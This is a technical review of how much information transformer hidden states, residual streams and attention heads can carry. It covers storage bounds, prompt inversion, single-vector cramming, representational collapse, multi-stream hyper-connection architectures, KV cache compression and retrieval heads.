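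### What fits in 16 bits per number

Computers round numbers, which limits how many states can be distinct. A vector of 768 numbers at 16 bits each holds 12,288 bits. Specifying one token out of 50,257 takes about 15.6 bits, so the vector can determine at most about 787 arbitrary tokens. In general,

number of tokens ≤ d_model × b / log₂ V

where b is the number of bits per entry and V is the vocabulary size. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) proves a related bound for prompts of m vectors. If the vectors lie within a radius r and the model cannot detect differences smaller than ε, it can produce at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) different outputs, where d is the width. For one vector whose entries can each take 2¹⁶ distinguishable values, this again gives 12,288 bits.

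GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, and specifying an arbitrary prompt of that length takes 15,992 bits. At 16-bit precision, there are at least 2³⁷⁰⁴ times as many full-length prompts as final states, so many prompts must share a state. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but ordinary text is more predictable, at roughly 5 bits per token for a small language model, so 1,024 tokens of it would fit in the final state.

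Coarse rounding can make even ordinary prompts collide. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, rounded the activations of Llama 3 and Qwen models, which directly limits the precision of their hidden states. There were no collisions at 8 bits and a few at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in 4-bit models, but they rounded the weights, and a model with rounded weights can still compute its states at higher precision.

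### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that turns hidden states back into text one token at a time. It runs the model on candidates for the next token and keeps the one whose state matches the observed state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

SIPIT needs the hidden state at every position. It has already recovered the earlier tokens when it reaches each state, so that state has to identify only one more, which takes 15.6 of the 12,288 available bits. Its success is therefore weak evidence about how much text one state holds. The same probably applies to *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026), whose decoder recovered 94% of GPT-2 inputs exactly from the full trajectory of states.

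Nikolaou and colleagues leave it to future work to recover the input from the last hidden state alone. They still conclude that if probes or inversion methods fail, "it is not because the information is missing". This follows from the theorem in exact arithmetic, but it does not mean that anyone can extract the information.

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze a language model and trained a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct the input from the last token's final state. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the decoder identified 34.8% of the tokens in 16-token inputs, 11.2% in 64-token inputs and 5.3% in 512-token inputs. Badger also trained smaller transformers with a width of 512. The decoder recovered 5.0% of the tokens in their 512-token inputs, hardly more than the 4.7% it recovered from an untrained network.

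These figures are lower bounds, because a better decoder might recover more. But Badger's comparison with autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their own input, suggests that width was not the main limit. A newly trained decoder recovered 33.5% of 512 tokens from an autoencoder with the same architecture and width. Badger's explanation is that predicting the next token usually depends on only a few earlier tokens, so training does little to make a language model store the whole input in one state. A transformer can also look up earlier tokens in its cache.

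### Packing a text into one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text a vector could hold when trained for that purpose. They trained a separate vector for each text, placing it before the text and leaving the language model's weights unchanged. They used up to 5,000 steps of gradient descent to make the model predict each token correctly. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could hold 1,568 tokens from a book at an accuracy above 99%.

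A language model predicts some of these tokens correctly without the vector, so the table shows how many additional tokens each model predicted correctly because of it, next to the storage bound at 16 bits. The last two columns show how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the book text, in bits and as a share of the vector's raw bits.

| Model | Width | Storage bound (tokens) | Extra tokens, books | Extra tokens, random words | Bits gained, books | Share of raw bits |
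|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 787 | 71 | 61 | 396 | 3.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 1,049 | 81 | 77 | 431 | 2.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,098 | 158 | 144 | 793 | 2.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 2,623 | 150 | 135 | 740 | 1.8% |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 2,098 | 132 | 129 | 713 | 2.2% |
| OLMo-1B | 2,048 | 2,098 | 406 | 257 | 1,901 | 5.8% |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 2,048 | 2,190 | 384 | 315 | 1,835 | 5.6% |
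| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 1,931 | 426 | 295 | 2,120 | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 3,862 | 1,094 | 623 | 4,866 | 7.4% |
| Mamba-130M | 768 | 787 | 66 | 63 | 371 | 3.0% |
| Mamba-370M | 1,024 | 1,049 | 113 | 95 | 585 | 3.6% |
| Mamba-790M | 1,536 | 1,574 | 204 | 187 | 1,012 | 4.1% |
| Mamba-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,098 | 349 | 283 | 1,600 | 4.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gained 28% of the tokens the bound allows, but only 7.4% of the bits. The bound counts every token as 17 bits, whereas the model can already predict much of ordinary prose, so the vector had to supply only about 3 bits per token.

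Width alone predicts the gain poorly. Among the transformers with 2,048 dimensions, the gain ranges from 713 to 2,120 bits. Pythia-2.8B gained slightly less than Pythia-1.4B, although its vectors have 25% more dimensions.

The measured capacity also depends on how well the search works. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, lengthened the text one token at a time and started each search from the previous solution. They gained 1,639 bits with Pythia-1.4B, about twice as many as Kuratov and colleagues did.

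Tarasov and colleagues also found a weakness in the 99% criterion, which Kuratov and colleagues had applied while giving the model the correct earlier tokens at each step. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, vectors reached 99.1% accuracy this way but only 0.4% when the model had to continue from its own output, because the few errors were concentrated in the first two tokens and ruined everything after them. One vector could still hold 1,438 tokens on average when Tarasov and colleagues required perfect reproduction. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) found that a frozen model can also produce several tokens accurately in a single pass, without feeding its output back in.

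These vectors do not resemble a useful summary of the text. When Kuratov and colleagues repeated the search from different starting points, the solutions for the same text were far apart, and points on the line between two of them produced errors. When Tarasov and colleagues added crammed vectors to ordinary prompts, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell even when the original text was still present, and the model almost completely lost its ability to generate correct answers. Blocking the vector's interactions with other tokens in the early layers restored performance. Cramming therefore shows that a vector can hold a lot of text, but not that a model stores text this way when it processes a prompt.

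### Inputs that a model cannot tell apart

States can also differ in exact arithmetic but be too close for a computer to tell apart. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, considered pairs of sequences that are identical except that one repeats the last token once more. They proved that the final states of such a pair become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer, provided that information about position fades with distance. Barbero and colleagues call this representational collapse.

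Averaging and rounding can give two different inputs the same stored value. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over a 0 followed by fifty 1s, and the stream stores the share of 1s, which is 50/51, or 0.9804. Adding another 1 changes the share to 51/52, or 0.9808. Between 0.5 and 1, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 has steps of 1/256, so both shares round to 251/256. Storing the same share in extra dimensions would not help, but storing the share of 0s would, because it falls from 0.0196 to 0.0192 and bfloat16 has much finer steps for small numbers.

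Barbero and colleagues compared Gemma 7B's final hidden states for prompts containing a string of 1s and prompts whose string had one extra 1. When the string was about 50 digits long, the difference between the states was already near machine precision. Strings of random digits had to be longer before the states converged, and in a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

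They also tested Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's leading models. When the prompt asked for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero, Gemini began to answer "one" once the string reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first and the prompt asked for the first digit. When asked to count ones, it often answered 100 for strings of about 100 or more, which suggests it was guessing a common number.

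Barbero and colleagues suggest that the first digit is easier because an early token has more routes through the attention layers to the final state. Their derivation treats attention weights as fixed, but a trained head can attend more to the last digit when the question requires it.

Gemini's errors are also weaker evidence of collapse than the measurements in Gemma. Gemini copied considerably better when given a hint that the answer was not necessarily a one. A hint cannot make the arithmetic more precise, so the model could evidently find the zero at lengths where it failed without the hint. Apart from collapse, counting is difficult because a head averages over tokens, so its output does not grow with the number of tokens.

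Later papers extend the theory. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the original theorem covers only a repeated last token, and proves a continuity result for decoder-only transformers. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses long runs of one token that follow other text, again using the fact that softmax spreads attention more thinly as the input grows.

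*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) proves that if a model adds up attention contributions from left to right and rounds after each step, one more repeated token eventually leaves the next-token prediction exactly unchanged. In bfloat16, for example, a total built by repeatedly adding 1 stops increasing at 256, because the format cannot represent 257 and rounds it down. With 32-bit sums, the total stops increasing only at about 16.8 million.

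These results are compatible with the injectivity theorem, which assumes exact numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues' collision tests used ordinary text and code, where long runs of one token are probably rare. Even so, their closest pairs resembled Barbero's case. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, these were usually two nearly identical pieces of code, one with extra line breaks at the end. Von Strauss also found that in longer contexts, the hardest prompts to separate were closer together relative to the number of tokens that differed.

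Collapse loses information through averaging and limited precision. Barbero's theorem applies at any fixed width, so collapse is not evidence that the hidden state has too few dimensions.

### What the next head can read

A difference between two states matters to a head only if it moves the head's attention or alters what the head copies.

Information can be recoverable from a hidden state without being readable by a head. Suppose a model stores tokens 37 and 42 as the single number 37.42. Every pair of tokens gives a different number, and a short program can recover both by splitting it at the decimal point. But a head can only multiply the number, and changing the first token by one shifts the result 100 times as much as changing the second by one. No multiplier therefore lets the head match the second token regardless of the first.

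Prompts can remain distinct even after their hidden states are projected into a space as narrow as an attention head's. In ten models, Bell kept only the 128 directions of the hidden state to which predictions were most sensitive. The typical distance between a prompt and its nearest neighbour shrank by a factor of about √(128/d_model), as it would for random directions. When d_model is 4,096, about 18% of the distance remains. That is more than enough to tell states apart in exact arithmetic, but it does not show that a head can pick out a particular word.

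A linear readout can recover far fewer tokens than the storage bound allows. Suppose a 768-dimensional state is the sum of k tokens, each stored along a random direction that depends on the token and its position. When a component reads one position, the signal is 1 and the interference is about √(k/768). The component can pick the right token out of 50,257 at least 99% of the time only if k is at most about 17, whereas the storage bound is 787. Training may find better directions than random ones, but a head also has far fewer than 768 dimensions.

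Llama-3.1-8B can read more than a thousand tokens from one vector, and Tarasov and colleagues' results suggest that it takes many layers to do so. They cut pretrained models down to their first few layers, fine-tuned them briefly, and repeated the cramming experiment. One vector could hold more text when they kept more layers, and also when the model was wider. Information that the next head cannot read is therefore not necessarily lost, because the layers in between may convert it into a readable form. A circuit diagram that draws a direct line from one head to the other would leave out those steps.

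None of these experiments measures what one head can read from another in a single step. For the induction circuit, a direct test would record the 64-number keys that an induction head forms after "cat" and after many other words, then check how often the query for "cat" gives the highest score to a key formed after "cat". A poor result would show that the head cannot read the label reliably, even if every prompt has its own state and a decoder could recover the word. Researchers would have to change the head's width to find out whether it is too narrow.

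## What happens when the channels are widened or narrowed

Changing a channel's width is the most direct test of whether bandwidth causes errors. If a channel is too narrow, widening it should reduce errors and narrowing it further should increase them. Retrieval accuracy should change first, because a model can often predict ordinary prose without retrieval.

Widening the residual stream of an ordinary transformer also adds parameters. In *Residual Matrix Transformers*, Mak and Flanigan (2025) calculated that doubling the size of the residual stream in a model shaped like GPT-2 medium doubles the number of parameters and raises the compute per token by about 94%. Most of the evidence on wider streams therefore comes from architectures that enlarge the stream but keep the layers almost the same size.

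### A matrix in place of the stream vector

Mak and Flanigan replaced the vector at each token with a matrix of D_k rows and D_v columns. The matrix stores information in the same way as the Mamba state that Koren and colleagues analysed. A component multiplies a vector x_p by a key q_p and adds the result to the matrix:

M = Σ_p q_p x_pᵀ

Multiplying the matrix by one of the keys returns the matching vector, plus interference from the others unless the keys are orthogonal. A matrix with D_k rows allows at most D_k orthogonal keys. A stream of 768 numbers arranged as 12 × 64 can therefore store up to 12 vectors without interference, while one of 4,096 numbers arranged as 64 × 64 can store up to 64.

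Each attention head has three learned keys for reading (one each for its query, key and value) and one for writing. These short vectors replace the head's usual matrices, so doubling the stream adds less than 1% to the parameters and compute.

The largest matrix model had 305 million parameters and a stream four times as wide as that of a 405-million-parameter transformer. It matched the transformer's final training loss with 58% less compute and 41% fewer training tokens, but took 4% longer to reach it because each training step took 7.17 seconds instead of 4.06.

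The 58% saving in compute overstates the effect of width. The matrix model uses about 28% less compute even on the same number of tokens, because short keys have replaced the attention matrices. The rest of the saving comes from the model needing fewer tokens.

Two other comparisons come closer to isolating width. A matrix model and a transformer, both with streams of 768 numbers, reached losses of 3.42 and 3.43, so the new storage method gave almost no advantage by itself. Mak and Flanigan also trained matrix models of the size of GPT-2 small with streams of 384 to 4,096 numbers, keeping parameter counts and compute within 1% across models. Loss fell with every increase in width. The widest model matched the final loss of the 768-number model with 23% less compute and 25% fewer tokens.

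This is good evidence that stream width limits small models, but it does not show what the narrower models lose. On the LAMBADA benchmark, where a model must predict the last word of a passage from its wider context, the largest matrix model had a perplexity of 25.2, against 61.3 for the transformer. On ordinary web text the two were much closer, at 18.4 and 20.6. The larger gap on LAMBADA fits the prediction that tasks relying on context gain most from a wider stream, although LAMBADA also tests abilities other than retrieval.

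### Several streams side by side

A more widely used approach keeps several streams. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, start with n copies of the token's embedding and update them at each layer by the rule

X_new = H X + b F(a X)

where X holds the n streams as rows and F is an ordinary attention or MLP layer. The n weights in a determine how much the layer reads from each stream, those in b determine how strongly it writes to each, and the n × n matrix H mixes the streams. The model learns all these weights and can adjust them for each token. The layer itself keeps its usual width, so the extra parameters and compute are negligible.

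The designers were trying to solve a training problem rather than a bandwidth problem. In deep networks, the usual ways of combining layers either weaken the training signal that reaches early layers or make the features of neighbouring layers too similar.

Even so, the design changes how components interfere. If the streams do not mix, a layer l reads the output of an earlier layer k with strength a_l · b_k, so each virtual weight between the two layers is the usual matrix product multiplied by this number. The number is always 1 in an ordinary transformer, but with several streams it can be close to zero, so a later layer can receive almost none of an earlier layer's output even when both use the same dimensions. For any one token, the table of these strengths has rank at most n, so additional streams allow more selective patterns.

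In models with about a billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, the ordinary architecture had a validation loss of 2.811. Hyper-connections with one stream did slightly worse, at 2.819, but the loss fell to 2.802 with two streams, 2.781 with four and 2.778 with eight. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, four streams made training converge 1.8 times faster.

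### Keeping the streams stable

Signals in the streams pass through one mixing matrix after another, so small increases compound. A 14% increase at each of 60 steps, for example, multiplies a signal by about 2,600. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found amplification factors of up to about 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters, along with a sudden rise in training loss.

Researchers at DeepSeek fixed this by requiring every mixing matrix to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that sum to one. The product of such matrices has the same properties, so repeated mixing cannot amplify the streams. Their method enforces these constraints only approximately, but it kept the largest gain to about 1.6.

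With four streams, the 27-billion-parameter model had a final loss 0.021 lower than the ordinary version, and training took 6.7% longer. Its score on DROP, which asks questions about a passage, rose from 47.0 to 53.9. But its score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, rose about as much, from 46.7 to 53.8, so the gain was not specific to finding information in the prompt. Scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday knowledge, rose by only one or two points.

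Other developers have adopted the idea. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models that use this constrained version, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes another model with four streams. The Motif developers also rescaled the write weights to stop activations from growing too large in deep layers.

One way to satisfy the constraint exactly is to average over every possible reordering of the streams, but the computation this requires grows quickly with the number of streams. Four streams have 24 orderings, and eight have 40,320. *KromHC* (2026) avoids this growth by building the mixing matrix from smaller ones.

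### Whether models use all the streams

A trained model with four streams has four times the space but may leave much of it unused. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) examined small language models with four constrained streams. After the first few layers, one stream supplied most of what the layers read and received most of what they wrote. It also held most of the interpretable features that the researchers recovered.

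The streams hardly mixed in the deeper layers. When Alimaskina and colleagues trained models with mixing switched off in five of every six layers, perplexity on web text went from 26.22 to 25.93 in the medium-sized model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one. On a different dataset, the large model's perplexity worsened from 50.95 to 55.15.

This seems to contradict Xie and colleagues, who found that mixing accounted for most of the benefit of unconstrained hyper-connections. Learned mixing lowered the loss by 0.022, and adding learned read and write weights increased the reduction only to 0.027.

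The order in which the parts were added explains much of the disagreement. The streams begin as identical copies. Without mixing, and with equal write weights, they stay identical, so the model effectively has one stream. Unconstrained mixing can scale each copy differently, and it was the first part switched on, so the differences between streams were attributed to it. Unequal write weights could have produced them too. Under DeepSeek's constraint, each row of the mixing matrix sums to one, so mixing cannot separate identical streams and the write weights have to.

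In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the streams duplicate one another. They trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters, set two streams to zero at a given layer, and then restored one of them. Depending on the pair, restoring a single stream undid 58–84% of the change in the model's predictions, averaged over layers. Streams 0 and 2 could largely substitute for each other, but stream 3 made up for the loss of stream 1 better than the reverse.

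The researchers found no case in which two streams were useful only together. Some of the extra width therefore holds duplicates, but recovery was incomplete, which suggests that the streams also carry some separate information. The results come from one fairly weak model, which passed a factual knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 prompts.

### Why eight streams are hardly better than four

The gains from doubling the stream stall, which suggests that its size is not the only limit. Two groups traced the stall to the layers' access to the streams. Each layer reads a single mixture of the streams and writes a single output vector, however many streams there are.

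*xHC* (2026) concentrates on how layers write to the streams. In a mixture-of-experts model with 2.5 billion parameters, increasing DeepSeek's design from 4 to 16 streams lowered the loss by only 0.006 and raised training compute by 32%. *xHC* gives the MLP layers more to write by adding versions of their output mixed with those at nearby earlier tokens. It also saves compute by updating only four of the 16 streams at a time. With these changes, going from 4 to 16 streams lowered the loss by 0.012 and raised training compute by 4%.

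At 18 billion parameters, the average benchmark score was 40.6 for the ordinary model, 44.8 for DeepSeek's design and 48.8 for xHC. xHC also combines nearby tokens, which gives information another route between positions, so these gains aren't purely an effect of width. In a 10-billion-parameter model with 16 streams, adding this step to DeepSeek's design lowered the loss from 1.998 to 1.984, which was almost all of the improvement from the complete xHC design.

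Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a sharper comparison in *GHC*, dividing each layer's attention heads or MLP channels into eight groups that each read their own mixture of the streams. The groups' outputs stay separate until the model writes them back, so different streams can receive different combinations of them. The total width of the layer's internal computation stays the same.

In a 430-million-parameter model without layer groups, going from four to eight streams lowered the loss by 0.0028, from 2.0351 to 2.0323. With groups, the same change lowered it by 0.0195, from 2.0161 to 1.9966. The rank argument above suggests that the extra streams help more with groups because grouping the layers gives the table of reading strengths many more entries, and setting those entries independently takes more streams.

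Unlike the ungrouped model, the grouped model can also give streams negative weights, which lets it subtract one stream from another. With four streams, negative weights alone lowered the loss by 0.0034 and groups alone by 0.0090, but the two together lowered it by 0.0196. Negative weights might therefore explain part of the larger benefit from doubling the streams.

Li and colleagues also tested a design in which each layer selects from the separate outputs of all earlier layers. These outputs don't have to share a running sum, yet the model's loss was 2.0322, the same as the ungrouped model with eight streams. Keeping messages separate seems to have limited benefit if a layer still has to blend them before reading them.

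That bottleneck comes from the multi-stream design. In an ordinary transformer, each head already reads its own set of directions from the whole stream. Mak and Flanigan's heads also have their own read and write keys, which may be why their models kept improving up to a stream of 4,096 numbers. *Virtual Width Networks* (2025) presents another design with a wider stream, and reports that expanding it eightfold more than doubled training speed and that loss fell roughly with the logarithm of the width.

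### More bandwidth or easier training

A widened model could have lower loss because its layers exchange more information, or only because it is easier to train. The table lists comparisons relevant to this question. Negative numbers are improvements. Because the models and datasets differ, only the rough sizes of the numbers are comparable between rows.

| Change | Study | Parameters | Change in loss |
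|---|---|---|---|
| Learned connection weights, still one stream | Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | 1 billion | +0.008 |
| Ordinary stream to four streams | Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | 1 billion | −0.030 |
| Four streams to eight | Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | 1 billion | −0.003 |
| Four streams to eight, without groups | Li and colleagues | 430 million | −0.003 |
| Four streams to eight, with groups | Li and colleagues | 430 million | −0.020 |
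| Four streams to 16, one output per layer | *xHC* | 2.5 billion | −0.006 |
| Four streams to 16, richer outputs | *xHC* | 2.5 billion | −0.012 |

The first row rules out the simplest training explanation, that learned connection weights help at any width. But with only one stream, there are also no alternatives to choose between.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Frac-Connections*, provided the missing control by splitting an ordinary stream into four parts, each with its own connection weights, without adding width. Training loss still fell by 0.012 in a 7-billion-parameter model and by about 0.014 in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Full hyper-connections converged considerably faster in the larger model, so width seems to help beyond what the flexible connections provide.

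An experiment by Alimaskina and colleagues supports the training explanation. Trying to reduce the dominance of one stream, they multiplied the initial copies by slightly different learned scales, so that the streams no longer started out identical. This barely changes the model's capacity, but perplexity on web text fell in all four models they tested. Loss fell by 0.009 to 0.077, and the largest improvement, which took perplexity from 24.61 to 22.78, exceeds any in the table.

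The matrix models remain the best evidence on the effect of bandwidth itself, because only the size of the stream changed across the sweep, though a larger stream might also have made training easier. None of these comparisons tests long-context retrieval in models that differ only in stream width, so they cannot show whether retrieval improves first.

The effects are also modest. In Li and colleagues' study, the best model, with groups and eight streams, has a loss 0.075 lower than the ordinary model's. That raises the average probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) by about 8%. The gain is valuable to developers, but an ordinary stream evidently carries most of what these models need to predict text.

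### Sharing and compressing keys and values

Developers have been widening the residual stream while narrowing the path that carries information between tokens. The key-value cache dominates memory use in long contexts, and several common designs shrink it.

In grouped-query attention, which Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues introduced in 2023, several heads share one set of keys and values. If the 12 heads in each layer of GPT-2 small shared keys and values in groups of three, the model's cache would shrink from 18,432 numbers per token to 6,144. Each head would still form its own queries and compare tokens in 64 dimensions. But the heads in a group would all read the same 64 directions at the source token for their keys, so a layer could read at most 256 directions for its keys instead of 768.

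Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one compressed vector per token, from which all the heads reconstruct their keys and values. In DeepSeek-V2, this vector has 512 numbers, plus 64 for position. Separate keys and values for its 128 heads would take 32,768 numbers. The heads keep their full width, but everything they retrieve from a token, apart from its position, passes through 512 dimensions of a 5,120-dimensional residual stream.

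DeepSeek's own comparisons suggest that the method of narrowing matters more than the amount. On knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, models whose heads share keys and values did worse than models with separate keys and values for each head, while models with latent attention did slightly better than those with separate ones. A tenfold reduction in dimensions therefore need not hurt performance if training determines which dimensions to keep. Those benchmarks mostly have short prompts, so they are weak evidence about long-context retrieval.

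Tokui and colleagues' sweep of head dimension, described earlier, is the clearest case of retrieval degrading first. They found that width matters more for queries and keys than for values. If this holds generally, developers should be able to compress values further than keys.

Current models widen some channels and narrow others. *DeepSeek-V4* combines multiple residual streams with two forms of compressed attention designed for long contexts. The report on a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), has the subtitle "Pushing the Limits of KV Cache Compression". These choices show what developers consider worthwhile, but the models differ from their predecessors in too many ways to isolate the effect of either change.

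### Sparing the heads that retrieve

Deleting old entries also shrinks the cache, but the effect depends strongly on which heads lose them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long text and looked for heads that attended to each word of the sentence as the model copied it. Fewer than 5% of heads did this consistently.

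Disabling these retrieval heads made the models fail to find the hidden sentence and invent an answer. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect on retrieval. The damage to other tasks depended on how much they used the context. Step-by-step reasoning got worse because the model has to keep referring back to the question and its own earlier steps. Performance fell less on questions the model could answer directly from what it had learned in training.

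*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a compression method. Retrieval heads keep the whole cache, and all other heads keep only the first few tokens and the most recent ones. The method cut memory use by up to 2.55 times in models with separate keys and values for each head, with little loss of accuracy on long-context or short tasks. In models that already used grouped-query attention, the reduction was at most 1.67 times.

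These results show that long-range retrieval depends on a small share of the heads, but not whether those heads are wide enough. A head that has lost its old entries cannot find a distant token, however many dimensions it has. Testing width would require giving the retrieval heads the full context but fewer dimensions, then comparing the effect with that of an equal reduction in the other heads.

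### Charging attention for every bit

Restricting the number of dimensions limits information only indirectly, since a single number can encode a lot. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, limited the information directly in a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and treats them as tokens.

The model has 36 attention heads. Murphy passed each head's output through a noisy channel before it reached the residual stream, and added a price for the information sent:

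training loss = classification loss + β × total information cost

The penalty measures how far each noisy message departs from a fixed random signal that carries no information, and it gives an upper bound on the average information transmitted. It acts as a soft cap because the model learns to send only information that improves classification enough to outweigh the penalty, and increasing β raises that threshold.

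Without attention, the model classified 69.2% of images correctly into 100 categories, compared with 78.2% for the unmodified version. Letting attention carry about 28 bits per 196-patch image, or about one nat (1.44 bits) for every ten patches, raised accuracy by one or two points. Increasing this to about 280 bits per image, or about one nat per patch, added roughly two more points. The first few hundred bits therefore provided less than half of the benefit of attention, and over much of the range accuracy rose with the logarithm of the information sent.

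When the penalty on sending information was highest, only one of the 36 heads sent anything. Four did at a slightly lower penalty, then 14 as it fell further, and all 36 when it was very low. The single active head seemed to mark patches that resembled others in the same image. To test this, Murphy pasted copies of a patch elsewhere in the image. The head's message shifted further as the number of copies rose from 4 to 16 to 64. A head with a similar function appeared in all three training runs.

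The tightly limited models are therefore readable, with a few heads sending what Murphy describes as fractions of a bit per image. But Murphy notes that "a wide gap remains" between them and the dense communication in models that perform normally. The readable circuit is the one a model learns when communication is tightly limited, and the study did not establish that an unrestricted model contains the same circuit obscured by noise. As the limit was loosened, the first head's function was still recognizable in other models, but less clearly, and most of the new heads had no close match.

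The task is also a poor test of retrieval, because a model that never exchanges information between patches still gets most images right. By contrast, a language model must move a name from one token to another to copy it.

### Whether wider models have more standard circuits

The widening studies above measured loss and benchmark scores rather than induction, so they do not show that wider models contain cleaner versions of the standard induction circuit. Alimaskina et al. and Peng et al. looked inside trained models, but they compared whole streams and did not trace how one head finds and copies a token.

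Wider channels might reduce accidental matches, as the scarce-dimensions explanation predicts, but they might also let the model support more specialized heads, which would make the standard account less complete.

To find out, researchers could start with Mak and Flanigan's sweep, which varies the stream from 384 to 4,096 numbers with almost no change in parameters or compute. They could run causal scrubbing on each model and check whether the standard account explains a larger share of the loss as the stream widens. They could run the same test for head width on Tokui and colleagues' versions, which have the same number of heads and the same number of parameters.

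Models with several streams would be harder to analyse this way because their read, write and mixing weights change from token to token. The connection between a previous-token head and an induction head can be strong on one sentence and almost absent on the next, so researchers would have to measure it on each text instead of relying on a single table of virtual weights.
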